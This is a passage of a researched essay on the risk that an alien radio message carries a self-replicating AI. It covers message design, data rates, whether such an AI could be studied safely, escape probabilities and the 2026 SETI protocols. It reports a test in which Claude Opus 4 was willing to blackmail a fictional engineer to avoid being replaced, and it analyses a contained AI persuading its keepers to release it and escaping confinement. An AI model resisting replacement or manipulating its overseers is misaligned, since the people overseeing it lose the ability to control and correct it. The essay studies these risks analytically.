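4. The senders store a number under a name and use the name in later statements. Further examples show a choice: if *x* is greater than 3 the result is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
5. They give a name to a whole series of operations, such as the additions and multiplications that produce the sine of an angle. The receivers can check that they have understood by comparing their results with the senders'.
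6. Now the senders describe a machine. It has a strip of cells, each holding 0 or 1, and a marker that rests on one cell. Every rule consists of five numbers: the machine's current state, the digit under the marker, the digit to write there, the direction to move and the next state. The senders show the strip after each step until the receivers can predict what comes next.
7. Finally they send a set of rules for a universal machine, one that can carry out any program written on its strip. The first programs produce things the receivers already know, such as the prime numbers or a picture of a familiar nebula. When these come out correctly, the receivers know that their copy of the machine works, and they can run a program whose output they don't know.

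The machine in the sixth step is a Turing machine, which is extremely simple. Turchin counts six commands for it and four for a variant called the Wang machine, and he estimates that the full circuit needs only a few tens of transistors. People have built one from Lego. The choice of machine makes little difference to the length of a large program. If the senders wrote the program for another universal machine, they could put a translator in front of the program, and the translator would stay the same size however long the program was.

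Busch and Reddick (2009) tested the early steps in *Testing SETI Message Designs*. Michael Busch wrote a 75-kilobit message in a language modelled on Lincos and similar proposals. Rachel Reddick received it without a key, with 10 to 20 percent missing from the beginning and about 2 percent from the rest. Working mostly with pencil and paper, she found the brackets first, then equality, integers, variables and arithmetic. After about twelve hours she had worked out that the message described the Sun and its planets, including one whose atmosphere showed signs of life. Five undergraduates also spent up to an hour each on it. Three found the brackets, and two of those also worked out equality and the notation for integers.

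Reddick found the move from mathematics to physics hardest. Busch had introduced units of measurement through ratios that are the same everywhere, such as the mass of the proton divided by that of the electron, and Reddick had to recognise them. A message that only carries a program can skip this part, because the machine in the sixth step has no mass, length or temperature. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) reports a suggestion by a researcher named Wallace to present arithmetic first, then Turing machines, and only later the spectrum of hydrogen.

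Busch and Reddick were both humans trained in the physical sciences at Californian universities. Reddick recognised the formula for water, and she already knew what the Sun is made of. The published solution gives the mathematical constant *e* as 2.78183 instead of 2.71828, an error that a human physicist would hardly notice because she knows which number to expect. Aliens might know the same mathematics but not have these habits of notation.

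The sixth step has the weakest support. The first three steps contain only true statements that the receivers can check against their own mathematics, whereas a table of rules is a set of instructions, and the receivers have to realise that they are meant to carry them out in order. Reddick learned from Busch's message how to store a number under a name, but the message described no machine and contained no program. Turchin thinks that code for a Turing machine would be easy to recognise, and McConnell presents CosmicOS as a fully worked example, but neither cites a blind test. One of McConnell's readers wondered whether aliens would use programming at all. That doubt matters less for Turchin's victims, since a naive civilization by definition has computers and so already knows what a program is. The step is probably feasible, but the evidence so far comes from the easier, earlier steps.

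### Missing bits

Errors do more damage to a program than to ordinary text, because a single wrong digit in an instruction can stop a computer. Receivers would probably also miss parts of the message, since they are unlikely to tune in at the beginning and the Earth's rotation would regularly carry the source out of a telescope's view.

Repeating the message answers this objection. Suppose the senders transmit 3.2 gigabits on a one-year loop and one bit in a hundred arrives wrong. If the receivers record three passes and take a majority vote on each bit, about 900,000 errors remain. With five passes there are about 31,000, and with thirteen there are probably none. These estimates assume that errors are independent between passes, so a telescope fault doesn't corrupt the same bits every year.

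Thirteen years is a long wait, and McConnell notes that repetition wastes much of the link's capacity. Better codes add less extra data, chosen so that a computer can use it to reconstruct whole missing stretches. The Reed–Solomon code does this on storage discs and in signals from spacecraft. The receivers would need to know the code, but the senders could explain it with another program in a plain, repetitive part of the message. Lost bits therefore make the transmission take longer but do not prevent it.

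### The bit budget

Size is a harder limit. At Turchin's 100 bits a second, the receivers can collect 3.2 gigabits a year, or about 400 megabytes. He thinks the naive stage, before they have a powerful AI of their own, may last only a few decades. If it lasts 30 years, they can collect at most 12 gigabytes in that time.

Centauri Dreams lists some of Carrigan's estimates for comparison. He put the effective content of the human genome at 0.05 gigabytes, an education up to graduate school at 1 to 10 gigabytes, and a lifetime of images, stored once a minute, at 1,000 gigabytes. His largest imaginary message, at 25 exabytes, would contain all the information in the world and a profile of every living person. Turchin cites him for two different sizes for the human mind, 1 gigabyte and 2.5 gigabytes. Such figures count a person's memories but not the brain itself.

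Existing AI models offer a more concrete size comparison. A large open-weight model, which anyone can download, has around a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had reached that size by 2025. At one byte per parameter, the file takes up about a terabyte.

| Payload | Size | At 100 bits a second | At 100,000 bits a second | At 1 billion bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
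| Busch and Reddick's test message | 75 kilobits | 12.5 minutes | 0.75 seconds | under a millisecond |
| Human genome, Carrigan's estimate | 0.05 gigabytes | 46 days | 67 minutes | 0.4 seconds |
| Human genome, uncompressed | 0.73 gigabytes | 1.8 years | 16 hours | 6 seconds |
| One person's memory, Carrigan's larger figure | 2.5 gigabytes | 6.3 years | 2.3 days | 20 seconds |
| AI model with a trillion parameters | 1 terabyte | 2,500 years | 2.5 years | 2.2 hours |
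| Carrigan's largest message | 25 exabytes | 63 billion years | 63 million years | 6,300 years |

Carrigan based his rate of 100,000 bits a second on two dishes the size of Arecibo's and a wavelength of 3 centimetres, and Leech accepted this part of his argument for senders within a few dozen light-years. But the rate falls with the square of the distance, so equipment that carries 100,000 bits a second over 30 light-years carries only about 90 over 1,000 light-years. That is close to Turchin's figure, but in 2018 he thought even a star 1,600 light-years away was probably too near for an attack, and at that distance the rate drops to about 35 bits a second.

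Lasers can send data faster. Hippke (2017), in *Interstellar communication. I. Maximized data rate for lightweight space-probes*, calculated that a transmitter one metre across at Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, could send a few bits a second per watt to a 39-metre telescope on Earth. At that rate, a one-megawatt laser would send a terabyte in a few months. From 1,000 light-years away, the same laser would send only tens of bits a second.

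Shorter wavelengths help because they spread less. Hippke and Forgan (2017), in *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate*, found that the physical optimum is an X-ray beam with a wavelength of about one nanometre, for distances up to a few thousand light-years. Their formula gives the number of photons that arrive each second as

*P D*ₜ² *D*ᵣ² / (4 *h f Q*² *λ*² *d*²),

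before gas and dust absorb some of them. Here *P* is the power, *D*ₜ and *D*ᵣ are the widths of the two mirrors, *hf* is the energy of one photon, *λ* is the wavelength, *d* is the distance, and *Q* is about 1.22. With a gigawatt of power and mirrors 100 metres wide, about 90 billion photons a second would cross 3,260 light-years. Even if only 3 percent of them survived absorption, the link would carry more than a gigabit a second, enough for a terabyte in about two hours.

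That beam would be only about as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Moon, and the Earth moves that far along its orbit in three and a half hours. To hit a telescope near us, the senders would have to predict its position more than 3,000 years ahead. Hippke and Forgan expect that a first attempt at contact would use a wider beam for this reason. If the senders widened this one to cover the whole of the Earth's orbit, the data rate would fall from a gigabit a second to about 1,600 bits a second, and a terabyte would take 160 years to send. The receivers would also need a 100-metre mirror, polished almost to the smoothness of single atoms, and it would have to be in space because X-rays don't get through the atmosphere.

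A star can also act as a lens, because its gravity bends light to a focus. Hippke (2020), in *Interstellar communication network. II. Deep space nodes with gravitational lensing*, puts the gain at about a billion compared with a direct path. *Interstellar communication. II. Application to the solar gravitational lens* (2017) calculates that a one-metre telescope at the Sun's focus would receive as much data as an ordinary telescope 13 to 75 kilometres wide. But the focus begins 550 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, and the best region is only a few metres across. *Engineering an Interstellar Communications Network by Deploying Relay Probes* (2022) adds that the planets pull the Sun around by about a million kilometres over several years, so the telescope must keep burning fuel to follow it. The telescope also has to sit directly opposite the transmitting star, so the receivers must already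 know which star to watch. This makes such links better suited to partners who have agreed to talk than to a self-replicating message meant for strangers.

Messages to strangers are therefore limited to the slow rates in the published calculations, unless the senders use more power. Delivering a terabyte within 30 years takes about 8,500 bits a second, some 85 times Turchin's rate. A host that had taken over the resources of a planetary system could easily reach that rate. With a million times the power used for the 1,000-light-year radio link, it could send a terabyte in about a day. The first senders may not have such resources, and they have to infect somebody before any host exists.

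### A small program that grows

The senders may not need a terabyte. Turchin relies on a *seed AI*, a small program that can learn and improve itself into a much more capable one. One argument that such a program could be small is that the human genome, which contains the instructions for building a brain that can learn, takes up less than a gigabyte even without compression. If evolution could specify a general learner in that space, an advanced civilization might too. The comparison somewhat understates the information needed, because a genome works only inside a living cell, and the gigabyte figure leaves out the great deal that the cell contributes.

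AI built by humans also suggests that the code can be small. A few thousand lines can specify how to build and train a large language model. Most of the bulk is in the training data and the learned parameters, and hosts could supply the data themselves. But a model that learned everything from human data would be our AI rather than the senders', with no particular goal of building transmitters. The senders' file must also contain goals that survive the training, and nobody knows how many bits that takes.

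A small file leaves more of the computing to the receivers. Training a leading AI model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which a curious amateur doesn't have. The simplest machines would also be much slower. If the receivers ran a terabyte program on a literal Turing machine with one bit in each cell, the marker would have to move one cell at a time to reach a number elsewhere on the strip, travelling about 2.7 trillion cells on average. At a trillion steps a second, a billion such trips would take 85 years. Turchin anticipates this problem and suggests that the simple machine could first produce the design of a faster one. That is reasonable, but it adds another stage that has to work, and the receivers must then adapt the program to their own chips. A large AI would probably need the cooperation of a government or a major company, so the tens of thousands of curious individuals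 in Turchin's scenario would be less dangerous than he supposes.

### Beaming genomes across the Galaxy

In *Kolmogorov Complexity, String Information, Panspermia and the Fermi Paradox* (2005), the physicist Vahe Gurzadyan proposed a different payload. He suggested that life could travel as compressed genomes, which he called information panspermia. Panspermia is the idea that life spreads between worlds. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that reproduces it exactly. A string that repeats itself has low complexity because a program like "print this a million times" is much shorter than the string, while a random string has no program much shorter than itself.

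Genomes can be compressed because they contain a lot of redundant information. Gurzadyan notes that recognisable repeats make up 46 percent of the human genome. Species also resemble one another. Mice, for example, share 98 percent of their proteins with humans, so once the senders have transmitted the human genome, they need to send only the differences for a mouse or a rat. Gurzadyan concludes that a short string, his "analog of Noah's ark", could preserve all life on Earth.

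His upper limit for the human genome, 10^11 bits, is higher than necessary. The genome has 2.9 billion base pairs, and each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to encode, so the total is 5.8 billion bits before any compression. His estimate of the energy is too low. He calculated that antennas the size of Arecibo's could send 10^11 bits over one parsec (3.26 light-years) for about a tenth of a joule. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, so little of the beam would reach the receiving dish that a tenth of a joule could send only about 20 bits. The theoretical minimum for all 10^11 bits is about 500 million joules, or 140 kilowatt-hours. Over 10,000 parsecs, the minimum is 14 terawatt-hours, roughly what the world's power stations generate in four hours. His conclusion that a civilization like ours could supply the energy therefore still holds.

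Compressed genomes would be hard to tell from noise. *Non-random structures in universal compression and the Fermi paradox* (Gurzadyan and Allahverdyan, 2016) therefore proposes looking for traces that compression leaves in a string and natural processes don't.

The main difficulty is that somebody at the receiving end has to make the DNA, put it in a suitable cell and raise what grows from it. Gurzadyan assumes that the senders' own self-copying machines have already spread through the Galaxy and will receive the genomes and rebuild the travellers. He estimates that this spread would take 30 million years at a thousandth of the speed of light. A self-replicating message depends instead on strangers building the receiving station, and Gurzadyan gives no reason why they would.

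### The payloads that remain

A computer virus sent without knowledge of the receivers' computers can be ruled out. A biological virus's genome is short enough to send, since 30,000 letters would take ten minutes at 100 bits a second. But the virus would probably not work in the receivers' cells unless the senders had studied life on Earth or life everywhere used the same chemistry.

A creed sent as plain text is nearly as weak, because it depends on the meanings that are hardest to convey. Blueprints for machines work better. They need shared units and materials, which Busch partly taught Reddick, and pictures would help. However, receivers can't check a blueprint step by step as they can a sum, and they may discover a mistake only after they have built the device.

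A Trojan horse program has the best chance. It needs arithmetic, logic and a willing receiver, and the senders can include tests that show whether the computer is working. If the program contains a capable AI, the AI can study its hosts, learn their language, and supply the blueprint or creed that the senders could not have written in advance. At 100 bits a second, the program would have to fit into about 12 gigabytes, while a faster link could carry something like today's large models. Retransmission adds almost nothing to the size, because hosts who have received the whole message already have the copy they would send on.

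## Whether a received message could be studied safely, and whether to read it

A Trojan horse does nothing until its receivers run it, so they might hope to examine it first and discard it if it looks dangerous. In *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, Michael Hippke and John Learned argued that no procedure can make examining a message completely safe. Their argument is strongest for a message containing an AI that people want to talk to, and weak for simple messages.

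### From paper to a prison on the Moon

The SETI Decrypt Challenge, a 2016 puzzle, used an invented message of 1,902,341 bits. That number is 7 × 359 × 757, so the bits fill seven black-and-white pictures of 359 by 757 dots. Anyone who notices this can print the pictures, delete the file and do the rest of the work on paper, where nothing in the message can run.

Reading a message on paper would not protect people from its meaning. Hippke and Learned imagine senders who announce that they will blow up the Sun tomorrow, which could cause panic even if it were false. A longer text might demoralise its readers.

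Paper is also impractical for long messages, so somebody will use a computer to read them, and that computer will run alien code. The 12 gigabytes that receivers could collect in 30 years at Turchin's data rate would fill about 2.4 million pages. Equations and diagrams are often hard to read until software draws them. Even TeX, a system for typesetting formulas, is a full programming language, so a file of formulas can contain a program. If the senders compressed the message, the receivers would also have to run the senders' unpacking program.

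That doesn't make unpacking very dangerous. A program written for a simple imaginary machine can only read and write digits on that machine's strip. To affect anything else, it would have to exploit a flaw in the software that simulates the strip, and the senders have never seen that software. Its odds of success are as poor as those Leech calculated for a virus. A virus hidden in TeX would also be unlikely to work, because the senders would have to know TeX. The risk isn't zero, as Hippke and Learned say, but it is negligible unless the code can learn about its surroundings and adapt.

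Hippke and Learned imagine a message that introduces itself as a friendly AI containing the galactic library, ready to learn our language and answer questions. A small government group keeps the discovery secret and runs the AI on an isolated computer on the Moon, with remote-controlled fusion bombs ready to destroy it. Carrigan had also recommended isolated machines. Hippke and Learned think such precautions are insufficient, because the experiment is pointless unless somebody talks to the AI, and it can then try to persuade its keepers to release it. It might offer them something valuable in return for small concessions, or appeal to their compassion. Each concession could look reasonable, and there is no obvious place to stop. If news leaked out, a public movement might also form to free the AI. They ask whether a democratic government could resist a majority that wanted this, and they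 expect that a dictatorship would eventually fall.

This is the better half of their argument, because the AI needs to understand only the people it is talking to, and it learns about them from the conversation. The research they cite on confining AI predates today's systems, which have since provided a little evidence. Cooper mentions a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 was willing to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. The test didn't measure whether trained guards would give in, so it supports only the claim that an AI might try. Michael Garrett, an astrophysicist at the University of Manchester, told Cooper that scientists might study a download in quarantine, without network connections, but that some risk of an outside connection would probably always remain.

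### Does some chance of escape make escape certain?

Hippke and Learned go further and write that if the AI has a non-zero chance of escaping in any single period, it will be free at some point. Let *p*ₙ be the chance that it escapes in year *n* if it hasn't escaped before. The chance that it is still confined after *N* years is

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ), multiplied up to *n* = *N*.

If the yearly chance of escape stays at 1 percent, the chance that the AI is still contained after *N* years is 0.99 to the power *N*, which shrinks towards zero. The AI has a 63 percent chance of escaping within a century and a 99.996 percent chance within a thousand years.

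But even if the AI's yearly chance of escaping never reaches zero, escape isn't certain if that chance shrinks fast enough. Suppose it starts at 1 percent and halves every year. The yearly chances then add up to only 2 percent, and the chance that the AI ever escapes is just under that. As long as no single year's chance reaches 100 percent, eventual escape is certain only if the yearly chances add up to infinity.

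| Yearly chance of escape, starting at 1% | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by a twentieth each year | 12% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| Stays the same | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| Shrinks by a twentieth each year | 8% | 18% | 18% |
| 1%, then a half, a third, a quarter of 1%, and so on | 3% | 5% | 100% |
| Halves each year | 2% | 2% | 2% |

In the fourth row, the AI eventually escapes with probability 1, but the chance that it has escaped would take about 10^30 years to pass 50%. Knowing that the AI would eventually escape is of little use without knowing how soon.

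The keepers might learn how the program works and correct their mistakes, which would lower the yearly chance of escape. But the AI would also learn about the keepers, and a movement to free it could grow. The weaknesses that Hippke and Learned describe, such as tired staff, leaks and changes of government, recur in every generation. A roughly constant yearly chance is therefore plausible if the experiment goes on indefinitely.

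A small yearly risk adds up to near certainty only if the yearly chance doesn't fall quickly and nobody ends the experiment for good. If the keepers run the AI for one year at a 1 percent risk and then destroy the machine, the total risk is 1 percent. A permanent end is less likely if the signal keeps repeating, because anyone with a suitable telescope can download the AI again and start another experiment.

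### Hippke and Learned's actual advice

The abstract of Hippke and Learned's paper states that people who want to avoid all risk would have to destroy complex messages. A 2018 post on a personal blog reproduced the abstract under the headline *Don't listen for aliens because they will just tell us lies*. But Hippke and Learned believe that the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large, and they strongly encourage people to read an incoming message.

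These positions are compatible, because a precaution that nobody can guarantee may still work nearly every time. Cooper, who reports the conclusion correctly, compares the risk to crossing a road, which people do many times a day. The risks differ, though, because we know from long experience how often road crossings go wrong, and a road accident doesn't kill everyone.

Hippke and Learned do not quantify the risk or the benefit. They suggest that a first message is "perhaps" much more likely to come from well-meaning senders than from malicious ones. Their advice depends heavily on that guess, as does everyone else's case for reading.

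### What friendly senders could offer

Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, sorted the possible outcomes of contact into beneficial, neutral and harmful. Detection by itself would be valuable because it would show that we are not alone. Friendly senders could also discuss mathematics and physics with us, help us end hunger and disease, or use their first message to explain how to avoid destroying ourselves with technology. Baum and colleagues thought alien knowledge would be less useful for social problems.

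We could get some of these benefits without running anything contained in the message. We can detect a signal without decoding it, and Cooper points out that a signal can't hurt us if we can't recover any content from it. A warning against a particular experiment could arrive as pictures or plain text. Turchin gives such a warning as an example and adds that it might be a lie meant to deprive us of a technology, but we could investigate the claim ourselves.

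Accepting a larger gift would require more trust. Garrett imagines aliens sending a large language model that would give us "huge insight into their world". This would be a modern Encyclopedia Galactica, the library of a civilization's knowledge that Carl Sagan popularised. In the Centauri Dreams dialogue, Paul Gilster imagines a society that wants to spread its knowledge and builds a beacon pointing to such a library. He admits that it is a bit of a strain to find reasons for aliens to broadcast.

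Baum and colleagues give three reasons to expect cooperative aliens. The first, which Jonathan Jiang and his colleagues share, is that aggressive civilizations tend not to last. The second is that evolution may favour cooperation in intelligent species. The third is that if endless rapid growth is impossible, the surviving civilizations will be those that learned to live within their resources, and they will not need ours. They also give counterexamples. A civilization might expand as fast as it sustainably can and consume Earth on the way. Another might value all lives equally and still destroy us because it could support more lives with our resources.

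Even friendly senders could do harm. They might describe their biology to protect us from their diseases, and someone here might use that information to create a disease. Their achievements might also demoralise us until our culture collapsed. Baum and colleagues did not estimate the probability of these harms, but recommended at least some care in analysing signals.

Reasons for optimism about civilizations don't show that the messages a receiver gets are safe. If a few hosts send most of the messages, as Turchin argues, almost every message could be dangerous even if almost every civilization is kind.

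### When a gamble is worth taking

Despite his warnings, Turchin also described how a message might save us. Some senders might know that most young civilizations destroy themselves and transmit a friendly AI to prevent it. Suppose that 99 percent of civilizations at our stage die out, and that a message is equally likely to kill us or save us. Running the message would then raise our chance of survival from 1 percent to 50 percent.

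If a friendly AI would certainly save us and a hostile one would certainly kill us, as in this example, we should run the program only when it is more likely to be friendly than we are to survive without it. A civilization that already had a 90 percent chance of survival would cut that to 50 percent by running the same message. Turchin therefore reserves the gamble for people who doubt they can build a safe AI themselves and expect a catastrophe.

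He also thinks that finding a SETI-attack would be a bad sign for us. Such attacks spread well only if new naive civilizations keep appearing without becoming senders, most likely because most of them die out. The discovery would lower our estimate of our own chances of survival and so make the gamble look better, but we would also know that the message was an attack.

A reader commenting on *Could a single alien message destroy us?* similarly argues that, given the danger from our own AI, it might be worthwhile to read a message with only a 10 percent chance of being unfriendly. By Turchin's rule, reading it would be worthwhile if our chance of surviving without it was below 90 percent. The commenter adds that if we could commit ourselves to sending only friendly messages, we could infer that many civilizations had done the same when they were in our position. This might make friendly messages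 common, although the commenter isn't sure the commitment would be worth making. The commitment also wouldn't stop a message that already replicates, and one host of such a message may send as many copies as millions of civilizations that keep the commitment.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defends the gamble on different grounds, which *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* restates. Suppose we are about to build an AI that we can't control. If the senders lost control of theirs too, we are doomed either way. If they kept control, their AI might be the only alternative to our own destruction. Christiano thinks we should then be happy for it to take over Earth. He judges the outcome from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing which party we will be, and we might as easily have been the senders.

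The "friendly" AI in Christiano's argument does what its makers wanted, which may or may not include keeping us alive, whereas Turchin's saves humanity. The argument is much less persuasive to someone who cares only about human survival than to someone who would also be glad to see an alien civilization flourish. Wei Dai, another writer on AI and decision theory, remains sceptical of it. One possible objection is that it counts the same moral intuition twice if people first value the aliens' success for its own sake and then give it more weight from behind the veil.

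If our own destruction were certain, any chance of receiving a friendly AI would justify listening. Otherwise, the decision depends partly on what share of messages come from AIs that serve their makers. An AI that had escaped its makers' control could broadcast itself just as well, and might do so more often.

These gambles involve running the alien program with no precautions. Isolation changes the odds, so the escape calculation matters here too. Suppose that a friendly AI would raise our chance of survival to 99 percent, a hostile one that escaped would kill everyone, and a hostile one that stayed confined would do nothing. Reading improves our chance of survival only while the total risk of escape is below these limits:

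| Chance that the AI is friendly | If our chance of survival is otherwise 1% | If it is otherwise 50% | If it is otherwise 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | no limit | no limit | 90% |
| 50% | no limit | 98% | 10% |
| 10% | no limit | 11% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 99% | 1% | 0.1% |

For a civilization with good prospects, a prison with a 2 percent chance of failure is good enough if half of such messages are friendly, but not if only a tenth are. If Turchin is right that dangerous messages vastly outnumber others, no realistic prison is good enough. The table also somewhat overstates the case for reading, because it treats the help and the risk as separate. Keepers who accept a cure or a machine design from the AI are letting some of its influence out of the prison.

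The format of a message could help indicate whether it is hostile. Hippke and Learned recommend that humans never transmit code, only text, pictures and music in simple formats that need no advanced computer. If well-meaning civilizations elsewhere reach the same conclusion, a message that contains a program is more suspicious than one that doesn't. Suppose one message in a thousand is hostile, every hostile message contains a program, and only 1 percent of friendly ones do. A message with a program would then have a 9 percent chance of being hostile, about 90 times the overall rate.

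### What the 2026 rules require

The current rules don't call for receivers to make any such estimate. They come from the International Academy of Astronautics, a non-governmental body whose SETI committee has kept a voluntary code for handling detections since 1989. The current version, the *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), is dated 1 June and replaced one from 2010. According to Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2026), in *A new version of the SETI protocols*, the committee voted to approve it in December 2025 and January 2026, before the Academy's trustees adopted it.

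Discoverers have no duty to disclose anything while they are still checking a signal. Once they have confirmed it, they should promptly inform the public, scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. Their report should include the underlying data and "any detected information content". They should share all the data with the international scientific community and store it in at least two places, in a form that other researchers can use. Nobody should reply until international consultations have taken place through the United Nations and other representative bodies.

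The declaration contains no quarantine rule. It says researchers should follow best practices for the "safe, reliable, and resilient handling of data" and protect the evidence with tamper-proof records and "precautionary protocols", but in context both instructions are about keeping the record intact. Garrett, who led the revision, told Cooper that the new rules don't expressly address the risk of a harmful message, though he thought the archiving instructions indirectly reduced it somewhat. That seems optimistic, because secure storage protects the data from loss and tampering, but wide access increases the number of people who could run a program in it.

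The revision dealt mainly with other dangers. In its press release, the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) lists false rumours, deepfakes and the harassment of scientists. It also says the process involved more than 350 researchers and practitioners, but Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) report in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that they invited more than 350 people to comment on the August 2025 draft and received 30 responses. The drafters disagreed over how strictly to forbid replies. They softened the wording in August, but the September draft and the final text both rule out any reply before consultation.

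Scientists should therefore wait for consultations at the United Nations before sending back a greeting, but they need nobody's permission to run an alien program. If that program were self-replicating, it would end up sending a far more consequential transmission than a greeting.

### Secrecy, review or openness

Turchin criticised the 2010 rules for the same omission. An earlier version of his argument did not propose banning SETI, but in 2018 he suggested strict additions to the code. Several of these additions conflict with the declaration that followed.

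| | 2026 declaration | Turchin's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the signal | Publish once confirmed | Keep secret among the finders and a few trustees |
| Content | Report it and share the data | Don't publish it in full, pass it to other institutions or store it on a computer with an internet connection |
| Alien programs and designs | No rule | Nobody may run or build them |
| Further reception | Monitor the source continuously | If the message is dangerous, ban downloads and jam the signal from a satellite |
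| The search itself | Continue | Postpone it until we have our own superintelligent AI or understand AI better, or concentrate it in one centre |

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the first draft of the script for the video *Could a single alien message destroy us?*, makes the milder proposal that reviewers examine candidate signals before anyone publishes them, so that a malicious one doesn't reach the whole internet at once. He also thinks a careful academic paper on the problem might persuade the SETI community to change its policy.

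Secrecy would be hard to maintain. The discoverers of a signal need other observatories to confirm it by looking at the same place in the sky, so several teams would know where the signal came from before anyone was sure it was real. Turchin notes that if the signal was strong enough, anybody who knew its position and frequency could download it with a private dish one to three metres wide. Jamming from a satellite might stop amateurs, but a government could put a receiver out of the satellite's reach. Turchin also reports an objection from Alexander Panov, who thinks that postponing the search wouldn't work and that a single international programme would have a better chance of enforcing strict rules.

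Secrecy could also make the danger worse. Turchin himself fears that countries would race to run a message because they couldn't trust one another's promises, and a rumour of a secret message would increase that distrust. Cooper thinks the greatest risk in SETI is that we fight over the information or hoard it. He would prefer several observatories around the world to record the signal, so that no country could keep it to itself. He concedes that the rules guarantee this only if civilians make the discovery, since military scientists might be less willing to share it. Independent experts with access to the message would also be more likely than one secretive team to find a trap, and they could check that team's claims about the message's contents.

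If a received program is published, a single reckless group with enough computing power could run it, however many experts warn against doing so.

Turchin's ban on running alien programs doesn't depend on his other proposals, so the Academy could add it to the present code and still require discoverers to publish what they found. The simplest version would extend the existing rule on replies, so that nobody should run a program or build a device from a message before the same international consultations. Like the rule on replies, it wouldn't be legally binding. The Academy has an opportunity to add the ban because it plans to supplement the declaration with guidelines on best practice and set up a permanent committee to advise on what happens after a detection.

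### Waiting for our own AI

In 2018, Turchin thought the best protection would be to postpone the search until we had a powerful AI that could act as an antivirus, which he expected to take a few decades. The wait may be shorter than that, because the AI systems of 2026 can already analyse long and unfamiliar programs and could help to examine a message. But they don't yet meet his condition, because an AI used for protection must itself be trustworthy, and our methods for controlling AI remain imperfect. Turchin also warned that even a superintelligent AI of ours might be defeated by an alien AI with millions of years of machine evolution behind it.

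Progress in AI could help us guard against a dangerous message, but it also strengthens the argument for taking the risk of listening. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* recommends normally avoiding alien signals, but calls listening a "plausible Hail Mary" if we are close to building an unfriendly superintelligence.

Receivers could postpone that choice by recording the message, studying any pictures and plain text, and leaving the programs alone. This carries some risk, because the recording might leak. The delay would do little harm unless a catastrophe was close, since a message that had travelled for a thousand years would be only 2 percent older after another twenty.

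## When a message arrives before a ship

A message can infect only civilizations that the senders' ships haven't reached yet, so the danger depends on how fast ships can travel. If civilizations spread at almost the speed of light, their ships follow closely behind their first signals, and few listeners hear a message before the settlers arrive. If they spread slowly, listeners across a large region of space hear the message first.

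### The shell of listeners

Imagine a civilization that begins to broadcast and to settle space at the same moment. After *t* years its signals fill a sphere of radius *ct*, where *c* is the speed of light. Its settlements fill a smaller sphere of radius *vt*, where *v* is the speed at which they advance. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the settlements occupy (*v*/*c*)³ of the larger sphere. The rest is a shell where listeners can receive the signals but have not met the settlers. Its share of the sphere is

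1 − (*v*/*c*)³.

Matthew Barnett, who also proposed reviewing signals before anyone publishes them, used this share to judge how dangerous listening is. At half the speed of light the shell makes up 87.5 percent of the sphere, at 0.9 of light speed 27.1 percent, and at 0.99 about 3 percent. (Barnett printed 28.1 percent for the middle case, but he put the settled part at 72.9 percent, and the two must add up to 100.)

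The formula assumes that the broadcast goes out in every direction, starts when the expansion does, never stops, and remains detectable at any distance. It also assumes that listeners are spread evenly through space and that the settlers keep a constant speed. It leaves out what hosts would do. A host that built ships as well as transmitters would start settling its surroundings far ahead of the main frontier, which would shrink the shell.

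Even when the shell between the signal and the ships is thin, the signal can arrive long before the ships do. If the ships travel at speed *v*, a listener *d* light-years away hears the signal *d*(*c*/*v* − 1) years before they arrive. At 0.99 of light speed and a distance of 100 million light-years, that is about a million years. A naive stage of a few decades is thousands of times shorter than this interval, but it has to fall within that particular million years.

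### A universe that is filling up

Barnett took his description of how civilizations spread from *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). The paper's "grabby" civilizations, called *expansionist* here, all expand at the same speed. They settle all the space they can reach, visibly change it, and keep it unless another civilization displaces them.

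If advanced life requires *n* improbable steps, the chance that all of them have happened by time *t* grows as *t* to the power *n*. With six steps, which Hanson and colleagues take as a middle value, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Since many stars will long outlive the Sun, nearly all advanced life should appear far in the future, which makes humans look strangely early. In the model, expansionist civilizations would explain this, because a species like ours can arise only where nobody has settled yet, and soon there will be no such places left.

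To estimate how often expansionist civilizations appear, Hanson and colleagues assume that our own date is a typical time for one to begin. This implies that expansionists already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe. Most of their regions would look much larger than the full Moon to anyone who could see them, yet we see none. Many places would have such a view if expansionists spread slowly, but if they spread fast, they already hold most places close enough to see them. Hanson and colleagues therefore conclude that expansionists advance at more than half the speed of light. They measure this speed relative to nearby matter, because settlers stop, build and move on. Barnett's formula therefore still holds in an expanding universe, with distances measured in coordinates that stretch with it.

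We would meet such a civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. In the two scenarios with detailed figures, even the earliest 1 percent of meetings come 19 million and 6 million years after a civilization appears. Any contact in the next thousand years would therefore almost certainly be by signal.

We already know that nobody has settled Earth, so it is more useful to use the model to estimate the chance that a signal has reached us anyway than to answer Barnett's question. Suppose that expansionists hold 40 percent of space and all of them broadcast. If they originate at random places, a location stays unsettled with probability *e*⁻ᵐ, where *m* is the average number of civilizations whose ships could have reached it. Setting this probability to 60 percent gives *m* ≈ 0.51. The average number whose signals have arrived without their ships is *m*[(*c*/*v*)³ − 1], which gives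 the last column below.

| Speed of settlement | Share of the signal sphere still unsettled | Signal's head start at 100 million light-years | Chance that an unsettled place is receiving signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1*c* | 99.9% | 900 million years | nearly 100% |
| 0.5*c* | 87.5% | 100 million years | 97% |
| 0.8*c* | 48.8% | 25 million years | 39% |
| 0.9*c* | 27.1% | 11 million years | 17% |
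| 0.99*c* | 3% | 1 million years | 1.6% |

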